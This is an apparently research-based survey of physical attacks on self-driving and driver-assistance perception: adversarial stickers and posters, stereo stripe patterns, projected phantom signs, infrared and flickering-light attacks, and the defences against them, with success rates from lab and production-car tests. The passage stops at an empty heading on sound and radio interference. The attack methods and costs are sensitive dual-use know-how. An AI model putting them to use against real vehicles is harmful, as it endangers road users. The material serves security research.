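Eykholt and colleagues trained two small road-sign classifiers, one on American signs and one mainly on German ones, and put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In the laboratory, they photographed it from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The American classifier classified the sign as "speed limit 45", the error the researchers had chosen, from all 15 positions when the stickers looked like abstract art and from 10 when they looked like graffiti. The researchers then fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 76 metres away at up to 32 km/h, and checked every tenth frame of the video. The abstract-art stickers produced the same error in 84.8% of those frames. Similar stickers computed for the German classifier succeeded from 80% of the laboratory positions and in 87.5%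 of the frames on the road.

Some margins were narrow. From 1.5 metres at 45 degrees, the American classifier assigned a probability of 37% to "speed limit 45" and 31% to "stop". The researchers had also cropped every frame by hand so that the sign filled the picture. With rougher, partly random crops, the stickers produced the chosen error 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other, although both still misread the sign at least 90% of the time.

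Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the pictures and videos from Eykholt's experiment through two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017). Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The group focused on the experiment's cropping. A tight crop, resized to a standard 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effects of distance and angle before the image reaches the classifier. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time. It also processes the sign's surroundings and often has more pixels to work with.

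This was a good objection to the experiment but weak evidence that detectors were safe. Eykholt's group had computed the stickers for a small classifier, so the stickers' failure against YOLO did not show that ones computed for YOLO would also fail. The same group tested this in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). With full knowledge of YOLO v2, they made stickers that hid a stop sign from it in 85.0% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A full-sized poster hid the sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors.

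Some printed patterns can fool a detector even when the camera is moving. But outdoors the detector still found the stickered sign in more than a third of the frames, and a tracker may need only a few of those detections to keep following it. Whether the car would then stop depends on the rest of its software, so finding out requires a closed-loop test.

### Why patterns transfer, and why they often don't

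The 2018 stickers came from a white-box attack, so a roadside attacker without access to the target network would need a transfer attack. This can work if the pattern disrupts features that both the surrogate and the target use. But the formula doesn't favour shared features, so the optimisation can also lower the surrogate's loss by exploiting quirks that no other network has.

Computing the pattern on several networks at once can make it less likely to depend on a quirk of one network, because exploiting that quirk doesn't reduce the loss on the others. The AdvAD method, from *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), does this by searching for the patch p that minimises Σ αₘLₘ(p), where Lₘ is the loss on network m and αₘ is that network's weight. The weights change during the calculation so that a network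 with a large loss does not dominate.

The table shows mean average precision, a detection accuracy score from 0 to 100, on a standard set of photographs with a patch on each object. A lower score means a stronger attack. AdvPatch is an earlier method that uses a single network.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| AdvPatch, computed on YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
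| AdvAD, computed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| AdvAD, computed on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 | 21.0 |

The last column shows transfer most clearly. When the attacker can use SSD to compute the patch, SSD's score falls to 21.0. When SSD is unknown, a patch computed on YOLOv5 alone lowers the score to 37.5, and one computed on AdvAD's two surrogates lowers it to 32.1. The second surrogate therefore recovers roughly a third of what the attacker loses by not knowing the target. Very little of this gain comes from the changing weights, since removing them raises the SSD score by only 0.1.

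SSD is the only unseen detector in the main AdvAD result, and it dates from 2016. Zhu and colleagues also printed their patches and photographed them outdoors, but they give only example pictures of the outcome, not success rates. Their results are good evidence for using more than one surrogate, but weak evidence about the undisclosed network in a particular car.

An attacker does not need a surrogate model if the target reports its confidence scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a method that uses only those scores and suppresses the detection in 77.5% of cases. However, the method computes a new patch for each image and, like other query-based attacks, does not work on a passing car.

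Networks that locate objects in three dimensions create a further difficulty because they convert camera images into a map of the surroundings seen from above, and this conversion depends on camera properties such as focal length. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) attacked six such detectors with AdvRoad, a method for making posters that resemble the road surface. A poster lying flat on the road is meant to make the detector report a car that is not there. In recorded street scenes, this false car appeared within two metres of the poster in 37% to 63% of attempts, depending on the detector.

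Wang and colleagues also tried a poster with an ordinary picture of a car, which requires no knowledge of the network. On one detector it succeeded in 45% of attempts, compared with 49% for the computed poster. On another it succeeded in only 6%, compared with 45% for the computed poster. So against some networks the computation mainly makes the attack less conspicuous to people, while against others it accounts for most of the attack's success.

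For their physical test, the researchers had to train a detector for their own camera and then compute a poster pattern to fool it. An attacker can't choose the detector in a stranger's car. The printed poster produced a ghost car in 49% of images in sunlight, 28% in shade and 20% indoors. The range is also short. The main tests placed the poster 7 to 10 metres from the car, and a car at 50 km/h covers those three metres in about 0.2 seconds, during which a camera taking 30 images a second captures about six.

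### Stripes that need no computed pattern

A system that measures distance with two cameras has a weakness that an attacker can exploit without computing anything on a neural network. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software looks for each point of the left picture in the right one and measures how far it has moved sideways, a shift known as disparity. Distance then follows from geometry:

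z = f · B / d

Here z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the two lenses and d the disparity in pixels. Closer objects have larger disparities. To find d, the software calculates a matching cost C(x, d), which measures how much the area around point x in the left picture differs from the area d pixels along in the right picture. It then picks the disparity with the lowest cost.

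On a repeating pattern, several disparities have nearly the same matching cost. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), where s is the width of one repeat in pixels and n is any whole number. Suppose f · B is 100 and the true disparity is 10 pixels, which puts the object 10 metres away. If its pattern repeats every 5 pixels, disparities of 5 and 15 pixels fit almost as well, which would put the object at 20 metres or 6.7 metres. A mismatch of one repeat therefore causes a larger distance error when the object appears too far away than when it appears too close.

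Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns. They trace the weakness to how cameras divide a scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two pictures. Small differences from these steps can presumably determine which of several near-identical matches the system selects. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The weakness also appeared in a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR.

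University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system judged part of that vehicle to be too close. Half a second of this attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack also worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. The braking result does not carry over directly to a printed poster, because a projector can show a pattern for half a second and then stop, whereas a print stays in view during the whole approach. The university adds that evenly spaced objects such as fence slats can cause the same error without an attacker.

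Repeating a texture is not always enough to mislead a network. When Xing and colleagues repeated a texture inside a small patch 7 metres away, the RAFT-Stereo network estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. Adding regular gaps between the repeats in both directions raised the estimate to 14.1 metres. The gaps turned the texture into a grid of stripes, so this result fits the Florida findings. Xing and colleagues then optimised the texture and the gaps together, and the printed patch also misled a commercial depth camera.

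A computed pattern can fool stereo matching in ways that plain stripes are unlikely to. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers a whole vehicle and blends it into the background in the depth estimate. But *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that patches optimised pixel by pixel transferred poorly between stereo networks. Stripes require much less knowledge of the target because they exploit the matching problem that every stereo system must solve, though they are no use against a car that does not measure distance by stereo matching.

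### Defences, and attackers who know them

Simple image filters can weaken an attack, but they can also cause errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked the network in openpilot, a driver-assistance system made by comma.ai. They altered the pixels over the car ahead in recorded video, which is easier than attacking with a printed pattern. For cars less than 20 metres away, the strongest attack changed the estimated distance by 34 metres on average. Blurring the image reduced the error to 26 metres, and random changes such as resizing and padding reduced it to 5 metres. But for cars 60 to 80 metres away, the random changes caused errors of more than 20 metres in the opposite direction, even when the image contained only harmless noise.

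Developers can also retrain the network on examples of the attack. When Wang and colleagues did this with an earlier road poster, its success rate fell from over 80% to less than 2%. That method produces a single poster for all scenes, so a network can learn to ignore it. AdvRoad can generate many different posters, and it still succeeded in about 20% of attempts after similar retraining.

Other defences look for the patch and remove it before detection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images, using 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. The tests covered pedestrians, not road signs. Against patches meant to hide a person, the detectors' average precision was 31 out of 100 without a defence. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that do not resemble ordinary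 images, and took 71 milliseconds per image. Another defence, PAD, reached 76 but needed about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres.

Those scores apply only to attackers who ignore the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can add it to the loss and compute a pattern that defeats both it and the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that this substantially weakened most defences without a mathematical guarantee. One of them smooths areas where pixels change abruptly, so the attacker computes a smoother patch. Two others, Zmask and Jedi, held up better because they detect properties that make a patch effective, such as unusually strong responses inside the network, so a patch without those properties is a weaker attack.

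PAD resisted best. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large, complex model, which makes the attacker's calculation difficult. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a better method may make the calculation easier. PAD also did worse than many other defences in tests with printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches. In a car, a defence that removes pedestrians from the image would have the same effect as a successful attack.

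Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee, but only for patches up to a set size and number. One of them, ObjectSeeker, checks every possible patch location, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. In a test with a single patch on the detector YOLOv3, it reached an average precision of 69, compared with 87 for NutNet, which has no such guarantee and which an attacker who knows how it works may be able to defeat.

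Attackers also face a trade-off, because patches that looked like natural pictures got past most of the defences but were weak to begin with. Without any defence, detectors still scored 71 to 73 against two kinds of natural-looking patch, compared with only 34 to 44 against three more conspicuous kinds. Patches also worked less well from further away. In the physical tests, average precision rose from 60 at close range to 85 at 9 metres, even though the tests used phone photographs of people standing nearby rather than images from a moving car.

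Bhupathiraju and colleagues tried existing defences against repeating patterns in stereo vision, and none worked. They propose comparing the similarity scores of the candidate matches so that the software can recognise an ambiguous area and suppress the false depth. This deals with the cause of the error and would also help with fences, which also have repeating patterns.

To use a printed pattern, an attacker only has to reach a sign, a road surface or the back of a vehicle. Computed patterns require knowledge of the target network or a good surrogate, while stereo stripes require little beyond knowing that the car uses stereo vision. The equipment is a computer and a printer. One print can affect every susceptible car that passes, and anyone can copy the file. Leaving aside tests on cars on sale, the strongest demonstration here hid a stop sign from a detector the attacker knew fully in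 72.5% of outdoor video frames.

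## Do printed attacks work against cars on sale?

Printed attacks have had very mixed results against production cars, whose networks the attacker usually cannot inspect.

### Stickers and tape on Teslas

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks on the lane recognition of a Tesla Model S. The lab had already broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so its researchers could feed in altered images and check whether the car still found a lane.

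The researchers first tried to hide a lane line. Patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest set that worked was so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines. A network that is good at completing broken lines might also detect a false one, so they tried to create a lane line instead. Adding three tiny squares to a digital image made the network report a lane with high confidence. The researchers then put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car, which was steering itself, followed them into the oncoming lane. An attacker could place such stickers without breaking into the target car. The lab did not report how many attempts it made.

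Tesla did not dispute that the car had followed the stickers, but replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. That defence would not cover a driverless car. Tencent Keen Security Lab published the reply with its findings, along with a similar one about a test in which a computed image on a television in front of the windscreen switched on the wipers.

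A year later, the security company McAfee made two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X with cameras from the supplier Mobileye, misread a speed limit. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) starts with an ordinary transfer attack, in which the researchers used their own webcam-based classifier to compute stickers for a 35 mph sign, then showed the sign to the cars. The cars read it as 85 mph. The researchers then tried fewer stickers, and the attack still worked with a single strip of black tape, about 5 cm long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. Many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it.

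A person can devise the tape attack without a computer, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. McAfee's own classifier had performed well despite randomly placed stickers, so the production car's camera may have been easier to fool.

Because of the misreading, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph when the driver switched on cruise control with a double tap of its lever. The driver braked well before the car reached that speed. McAfee found no other way to trigger the acceleration and called the work "highly academic at this time". In a very limited test, a 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera did not repeat the misreading.

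Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1 in an automated driving*, reported Mobileye's response that the altered sign could also fool human drivers and that it had designed the system to assist a driver, not to replace one. Mobileye added that autonomous vehicles would also use other data, such as crowd-sourced maps. A map that lists the limit as 35 would contradict a camera that reads 85, but a map can't help with temporary signs it doesn't include. Tesla did not answer Beene's questions. According to McAfee, both companies had welcomed the findings but had no plans at the time to fix the older cars.

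### Thirty combinations on four cars

Each of these demonstrations involved a single make of car, so they could not show how common the weakness was. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. (The lead researcher is Ningfei Wang of the University of California, Irvine, not the Wang of the AdvRoad posters.) To protect the manufacturers, they disclosed only that the four were among five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

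The cars, labelled C1 to C4, did not all read the same signs. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both. This gave five pairs of car and sign. On each pair, the researchers tried three published hiding attacks, chosen because their inventors had shown that they transferred between networks in the physical world:

- RP2, the 2018 stickers with which Eykholt's group hid a stop sign from YOLO
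- SIB, from a 2019 paper called "Seeing isn't Believing"
- FTE, from the 2022 paper "Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles"

None of the attacks' inventors had released their code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the original networks. The group computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for 30 combinations in all.

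The tests took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. A driver approached each sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, each hid the stop sign from C2 three times out of three. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

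The published transfer rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, yet produced one of the two successes. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, but failed in all ten of its combinations, on all four cars. Its inventors had previously succeeded with it on a speed limit sign and one unnamed "brand-new vehicle", according to the University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system*.

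The 6.67% is an average over all the patterns, so it understates what a patient attacker could do by renting a car of the target model, trying six patterns and keeping the one that works. At least one pattern hid a stop sign from one of the two cars that read stop signs, but no pattern hid a speed limit sign from any of three cars. An attacker who knows which model to expect is therefore in a much better position than one who has to fool any passing car.

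### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that one reason for the failures was a feature they call spatial memorisation. Once a car with this feature detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it passes that position. An ordinary object tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

To test for this memory, the researchers parked each car, displayed a real sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, but C1 never did. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and C2 kept displaying the stop sign until it reached that spot. The longest wait was 60 seconds, so the memory may last much longer.

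Storing detected signs makes sense, because a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view of it. But it means that a pattern meant to hide a sign must work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store the sign, whereas a pattern meant to create a false one only has to work once.

Suppose the car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign during its approach, and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*. Hiding requires success every time, so the probabilities multiply. Appearing fails only if every attempt fails:

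hiding = pⁿ

appearing = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten chances and an attack that works 90% of the time, hiding succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches, while appearing almost always succeeds. If the attack works half the time, hiding succeeds in about 0.1% of approaches and appearing in 99.9%. To succeed in half of all approaches, a hiding attack has to work at 93% of the chances and an appearing attack at 7%.

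The assumption of independence is a simplification, because two images taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, and a pattern that fools the network in one will probably fool it in the next. If every image in an approach gave the same result, both kinds of attack would succeed with probability *p*. Real approaches lie between full independence and identical results, so the advantage of appearing attacks is smaller than the formulas suggest.

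Wang and colleagues' own metrics, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing, allow the success rate to vary with distance. They divide the distance *d* from which the car can normally detect the sign into stretches, here numbered 1 to *k*, and measure the share of images *fᵢ* in which the attack works in each stretch:

SysHA = ∏ᵢ fᵢ^(d / kvt)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d / kvt)

Here *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the minimum time it needs to store a sign. The car covers *vt* metres in that time, so it has *d / vt* chances to store the sign over the whole approach, and *d / kvt* in each stretch. For example, a car travelling at 30 mph that needs half a second to store a sign and can detect it from 30 metres has between four and five chances.

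In these formulas, a hiding attack can fail because it works poorly over one part of the car's approach. RP2 hid a stop sign from the network it was computed for in almost every image taken at 20 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of images at 5 to 10 metres. Its average was 56.8%, but a car that remembers the signs it detects would almost always have stored this one before passing it. The researchers couldn't measure *t* exactly, so they averaged the results over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The table shows these results for stop signs, with the transfer figures averaged over six networks.

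| Attack | White-box, per image | White-box, with memory | Transfer, per image | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB, hiding | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE, hiding | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| SIB, appearing | 29.1% | 87.6% | 31.7% | 64.2% |

When success is measured on single images, SIB's white-box hiding attack succeeds three times as often as its appearing attack. When the measure also accounts for memory, the appearing attack succeeds about twice as often as the hiding attack. Even with full knowledge of the network, two of the three hiding attacks would succeed on fewer than one in fourteen approaches.

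Memory also makes improvements to an appearing attack matter less. Placing a small pattern inside a larger one, so that one works close up and the other from far away, raised RP2's appearing rate from 67.6% to 82.8% of images. With memory included, the rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

However, memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. All six patterns failed on C1, which has no such memory, and two of them worked on C2, which does. The simplest explanation for C1 is that the patterns didn't transfer to its network. On C2, the two successful patterns must have worked throughout an approach that lasted more than 20 seconds. Nobody outside the company knows why its stop-sign detection was so vulnerable when its speed-limit detection was not.

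Manufacturers could adjust how long a car must see a sign before storing it. A longer time would block false signs that the network reports only briefly. But it would also give the car fewer chances to store a real sign, which would make real signs easier to hide. In the formulas, raising *t* lowers SysAA and raises SysHA.

### How far the results reach

Hiding the sign was probably harder at low speed in the car park than it would be on a road, because a slow car has more time to detect it. Suppose an attack works in 90% of images at every distance, and the car can detect the sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it. Wang and colleagues' formula then predicts that hiding succeeds in about 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The 28 failures are therefore weaker evidence of safety at normal speeds than they appear, although a faster car's images may also be more blurred,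 which could weaken the attack.

Three runs per combination are also very few, so the overall result is more reliable than the result for any single combination. An attack that worked on 63% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. The researchers considered more runs impractical because testing one car already took over two hours, and the light would have changed during a longer session.

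The measure of success also leaves out some harm. If a car first displays a stop sign from five metres away, the attack counts as a failure, but at 50 km/h the car can no longer stop in time. The test could also overstate how well the attacks work on real signs, because the temporary signs on the roof were not on any map. A car that checks its camera against a map might still register a real stop sign that the camera misses, although the researchers found no evidence that the brands they tested do this.

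Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, including one they did not test, and a brand's other models may use different cameras or software. The results also cover only one generation of cars.

UC Irvine's announcement (2025) claimed more than the data supported. It said that stickers "can confuse self-driving vehicles" and that anyone could make them using a computer with a graphics card, free software and a colour printer. The cars tested were driver-assistance models, and most of the stickers had no effect on them. The lead researcher also said that the systems' memory of detected signs made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". This follows from the arithmetic, but the group's tests on the four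 cars covered only attacks that hide signs.

### False signs on two production cars

A later study, which shares two authors with the four-car test, did try appearing attacks on cars on sale. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, which uses an AI image generator to design posters meant to look like street art or a logo to people but like a particular traffic sign to a detector. DiffSign adjusts the generator's output until YOLOv5 detects the chosen sign, while discouraging features that people would recognise, such as the word "STOP".

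The researchers tested the posters on two unnamed cars from leading brands, on a sunny afternoon. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The posters stood either directly ahead of the car or off to the side. A driver passed each one ten times while an observer in the back watched the displays. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and made sure it no longer had the sign in memory. The displays showed the false sign in 97% of all passes.

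This result matches the calculation for memory, but the four-car test also differed in its cars, signs and method of computing the pattern. DiffSign also transferred unusually well between networks. On a sunny day, a poster computed on YOLOv5 made six other detectors report a false stop sign in 64% to 100% of images. At night, the rate on YOLOv5 itself was only 47.8%, but ten independent chances at that rate would still produce at least one false detection in 99.8% of approaches.

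An attacker could get the same result with an ordinary fake sign, which needs no computation. DiffSign's advantage is that it disguises the attack, though only partly. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the posters for real signs, compared with 90% for genuine ones, but only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. A passer-by might well notice a DiffSign poster without knowing what it was for.

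In both university studies, the production cars only displayed a wrong symbol or failed to display one. In the older company tests, the Teslas steered or accelerated wrongly. The university studies are better evidence of how often printed attacks work on production cars, and the company tests are better evidence of what can happen when a car acts on the error.

A printed attack on a car on sale requires access only to the roadside or road surface, and no equipment more specialised than a computer and printer. McAfee's tape required no knowledge of the perception model, but a computed pattern needs a good surrogate model. One print can affect every susceptible car that passes, though it may fail on other car models. The strongest demonstrations are the tape that made a Tesla accelerate and the posters that put false signs on two cars' displays in 97% of passes.

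## What can light, sound and radio interference do to a vehicle's cameras?

An attacker can send light, sound, heat or radio waves towards a camera and switch them off afterwards, whereas a printed pattern stays beside the road until someone removes it. These signals interfere with different parts of the camera, from the lens and shutter to the software that assembles the image, so a car's vulnerability depends on the type of camera it has.

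### Projected images

An attacker can project an image of a pedestrian or traffic sign onto a surface. The camera records the projected light accurately, and the network detects a pedestrian or sign because the image looks like one. In *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019), a drone carrying a portable projector showed a false traffic sign to a moving car, and the car's Mobileye driver-assistance unit detected it as a real sign.

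The same group then tested a Tesla Model X. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues found that Autopilot braked for a projected image of a pedestrian on the road, even though the car's radar and ultrasonic sensors had no solid pedestrian to detect. The researchers suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy when its sensors disagree. Their first paper on the subject, also called *Phantom of the ADAS*, reports that such images could also make a car steer into the oncoming lane.

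The image can be very brief. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, inserted a stop sign into an advertisement for half a second and played it on a television on a campus road to stand in for a digital billboard. A Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. They also report success with a sign that lasted 125 milliseconds. This fits the earlier calculation for cars that remember signs, where a false sign only has to register once.

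This is the only attack in this section that made a production car brake. The attacker needs a surface or screen in the camera's view, a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment and no knowledge of the neural network. But the demonstration paper gives no success rate, and its results apply to Tesla hardware and software from around 2020. The paper also argues that an attacker could work remotely by hacking a billboard, but it doesn't demonstrate such a hack, which would take skills that using a projector does not.

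A car could ignore signs that appear only briefly, but this would make real signs easier to hide. Nassi and colleagues instead built GhostBusters, a detector that uses four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth from the camera image alone. It reached a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. Even rare mistakes would matter on the road, because a car that wrongly classifies a real pedestrian as a projection may not brake.

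### Infrared light

People can't see light with a wavelength above about 760 nanometres, but the image sensors typically used in automated vehicles also respond to near-infrared light, from 780 to 1,000 nanometres. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) explains that this light appears in the image as red, purple or magenta. An attacker can therefore use it to put a pattern on a traffic sign that passers-by can't see but that appears coloured in the camera image.

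*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack of this kind that makes a network read a sign as a label the attacker chooses. The equipment costs less than 50 dollars. With the camera fixed at positions that imitated different places in the lane, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average in almost every position. It was weaker where the light source's own reflection became prominent on the sign. Outdoor tests used a car approaching from 30 metres away at 10 and 30 km/h.

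An infrared filter over the sensor blocks the light that infrared attacks use. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* that an earlier attack, which reflected an infrared laser off a sign, works only on cameras without such a filter. However, a filter also blocks infrared light that could help the camera at night. For cameras without one, the near-infrared study proposes software that looks for the altered area, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of up to 99%.

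### Stripes from a rolling shutter

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image one row at a time from top to bottom. If a lamp flickers during this process, some rows receive more of its light than others, and the image shows horizontal stripes. A lamp that changes colour produces coloured stripes. The flicker is too fast for people to see, so the light looks steady to them.

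Guo and colleagues express the brightness of row v as

A + L · g(v), with g(v) = (1/T) ∫ f(t) dt from t = vr to t = vr + T

Here A is the brightness under ordinary light, L is what the lamp would add if it stayed fully on, and f(t) is the lamp's output at time t, between 0 and 1. Each row starts r seconds after the row above it and collects light for T seconds, so g(v) is the lamp's average output during that row's exposure.

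Shorter exposures make the stripes sharper. In the camera that Guo and colleagues attacked, each row starts 30 millionths of a second after the previous one. With an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, a very short flash reaches about 33 rows. A sign 75 cm tall fills about 150 rows of the image at 20 metres, enough for several stripes. With an exposure of 1/250 of a second, the same flash spreads over about 133 rows and tints nearly the whole sign. In laboratory tests with that exposure, the attack never produced the attacker's chosen label at any distance.

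The attack is also harder on a moving car, because the sign grows and shifts in the image as the car approaches. A system called GhostStripe tracks the car from the roadside and keeps adjusting the flicker of a lamp aimed at the sign. Its first version needs no contact with the car, but the attacker can't control which wrong label results. The second version can produce a chosen label, but someone, such as a mechanic working with the attacker, must first attach a sensor to the camera's power cable.

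The road tests used a real car and the main camera from the reference design of Apollo, Baidu's automated driving system. The car approached a stop sign in daylight at about 10 km/h, and the whole sign was in the camera's view from 32 to 10 metres away. The first version made the network misread the sign in 81.5% of frames on average when the attackers knew the network fully, and in 73.4% when they could only query it. The second version made the network output the attackers' chosen label, "priority road", in 83.2% and 82.4% of frames respectively. Results at 20 and 30 km/h showed no clear difference. The 94% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from the best run.

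Even the black-box version requires the camera's specifications and a copy of the network that the attacker can run, which a stranger at the roadside would rarely have. The researchers also tested the attack on a network they had trained themselves, so the network's errors did not affect how a car drove. The attack was weakest at long range. When the sign first came into view, the network still read it correctly in at least 22% of frames, so a car that keeps a record of signs might record the right one before the stripes took full effect.

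A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, would stop the attack, and so would exposing the rows in a random order, but both add cost. A second camera with different specifications would usually read the sign correctly, but some systems give one camera priority, and the attacker can target that one. Lighting also limits the attack. Direct sunlight overwhelms the lamp, and in dim conditions cameras tend to use longer exposures, which blur the stripes.

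Other rolling-shutter attacks shine a laser into the lens. According to Guo and colleagues, *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) reported that laser patterns added to images made detectors miss up to 75% of objects and, in a simulator, delayed braking for pedestrians and cyclists. Hitting the lens of a moving car is much harder than lighting a fixed sign.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

A single exposure often can't capture both a dark road and bright headlights. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal HDR (high dynamic range). It assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that assumption with a pulsed light. The extra light in each exposure is roughly

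Q = E · (time the light is on during that exposure)

where E is the strength of the light that reaches the camera. On one commercial sensor, the exposures last about 0.8, 6 and 50 milliseconds, so a pulse can fall within the longest and miss the shortest. The merging software then receives exposures that contradict each other, and its output may be too bright, patchy or, surprisingly, almost black.

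The attacker needs a clear line of sight but no knowledge of the HDR merging software or exact timing. Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors from 2 metres away. The pulses made half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro at least 80% darker than a steady light of equal brightness did, while several other cameras mostly produced brighter images. In one camera without HDR, 27% of frames also lost at least half their brightness, so HDR merging isn't the only weak point.

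The vehicle test used a comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot, in a parked car with the light 3 metres straight ahead. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. Openpilot's display showed neither the green line of a planned path nor the red line of a blocked one. The areas around a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, and the test did not measure whether openpilot still detected the sign or the pedestrian.

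The short range makes this attack hard to use in traffic. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8% even at the closest distance. An attacker could more plausibly target a robotaxi waiting at the kerb at night, though a person could also block the car without a lamp by standing in front of it.

The proposed defence discards an exposure whose brightness doesn't fit the others. It caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated cases and reduced the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. But the simulations corrupted only the longest exposure. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per image, about three times the gap between images at 30 per second. Sensors that capture the different exposures simultaneously largely avoid the problem.

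Flickering LED lamps can also disrupt merged exposures without any attacker, so defences have to cope with ordinary street lighting. *PaniCar* (2025) deals with a related hazard, the effect of emergency-vehicle lights on driver-assistance systems. A remedy for one kind of flicker may make a camera more vulnerable to another. Domeke and colleagues note that engineers use longer exposures and multiple exposures to record LED lights reliably. Longer exposures would blur GhostStripe's pattern, but pulsed-light attacks exploit multiple exposures.

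### Sound and radio interference

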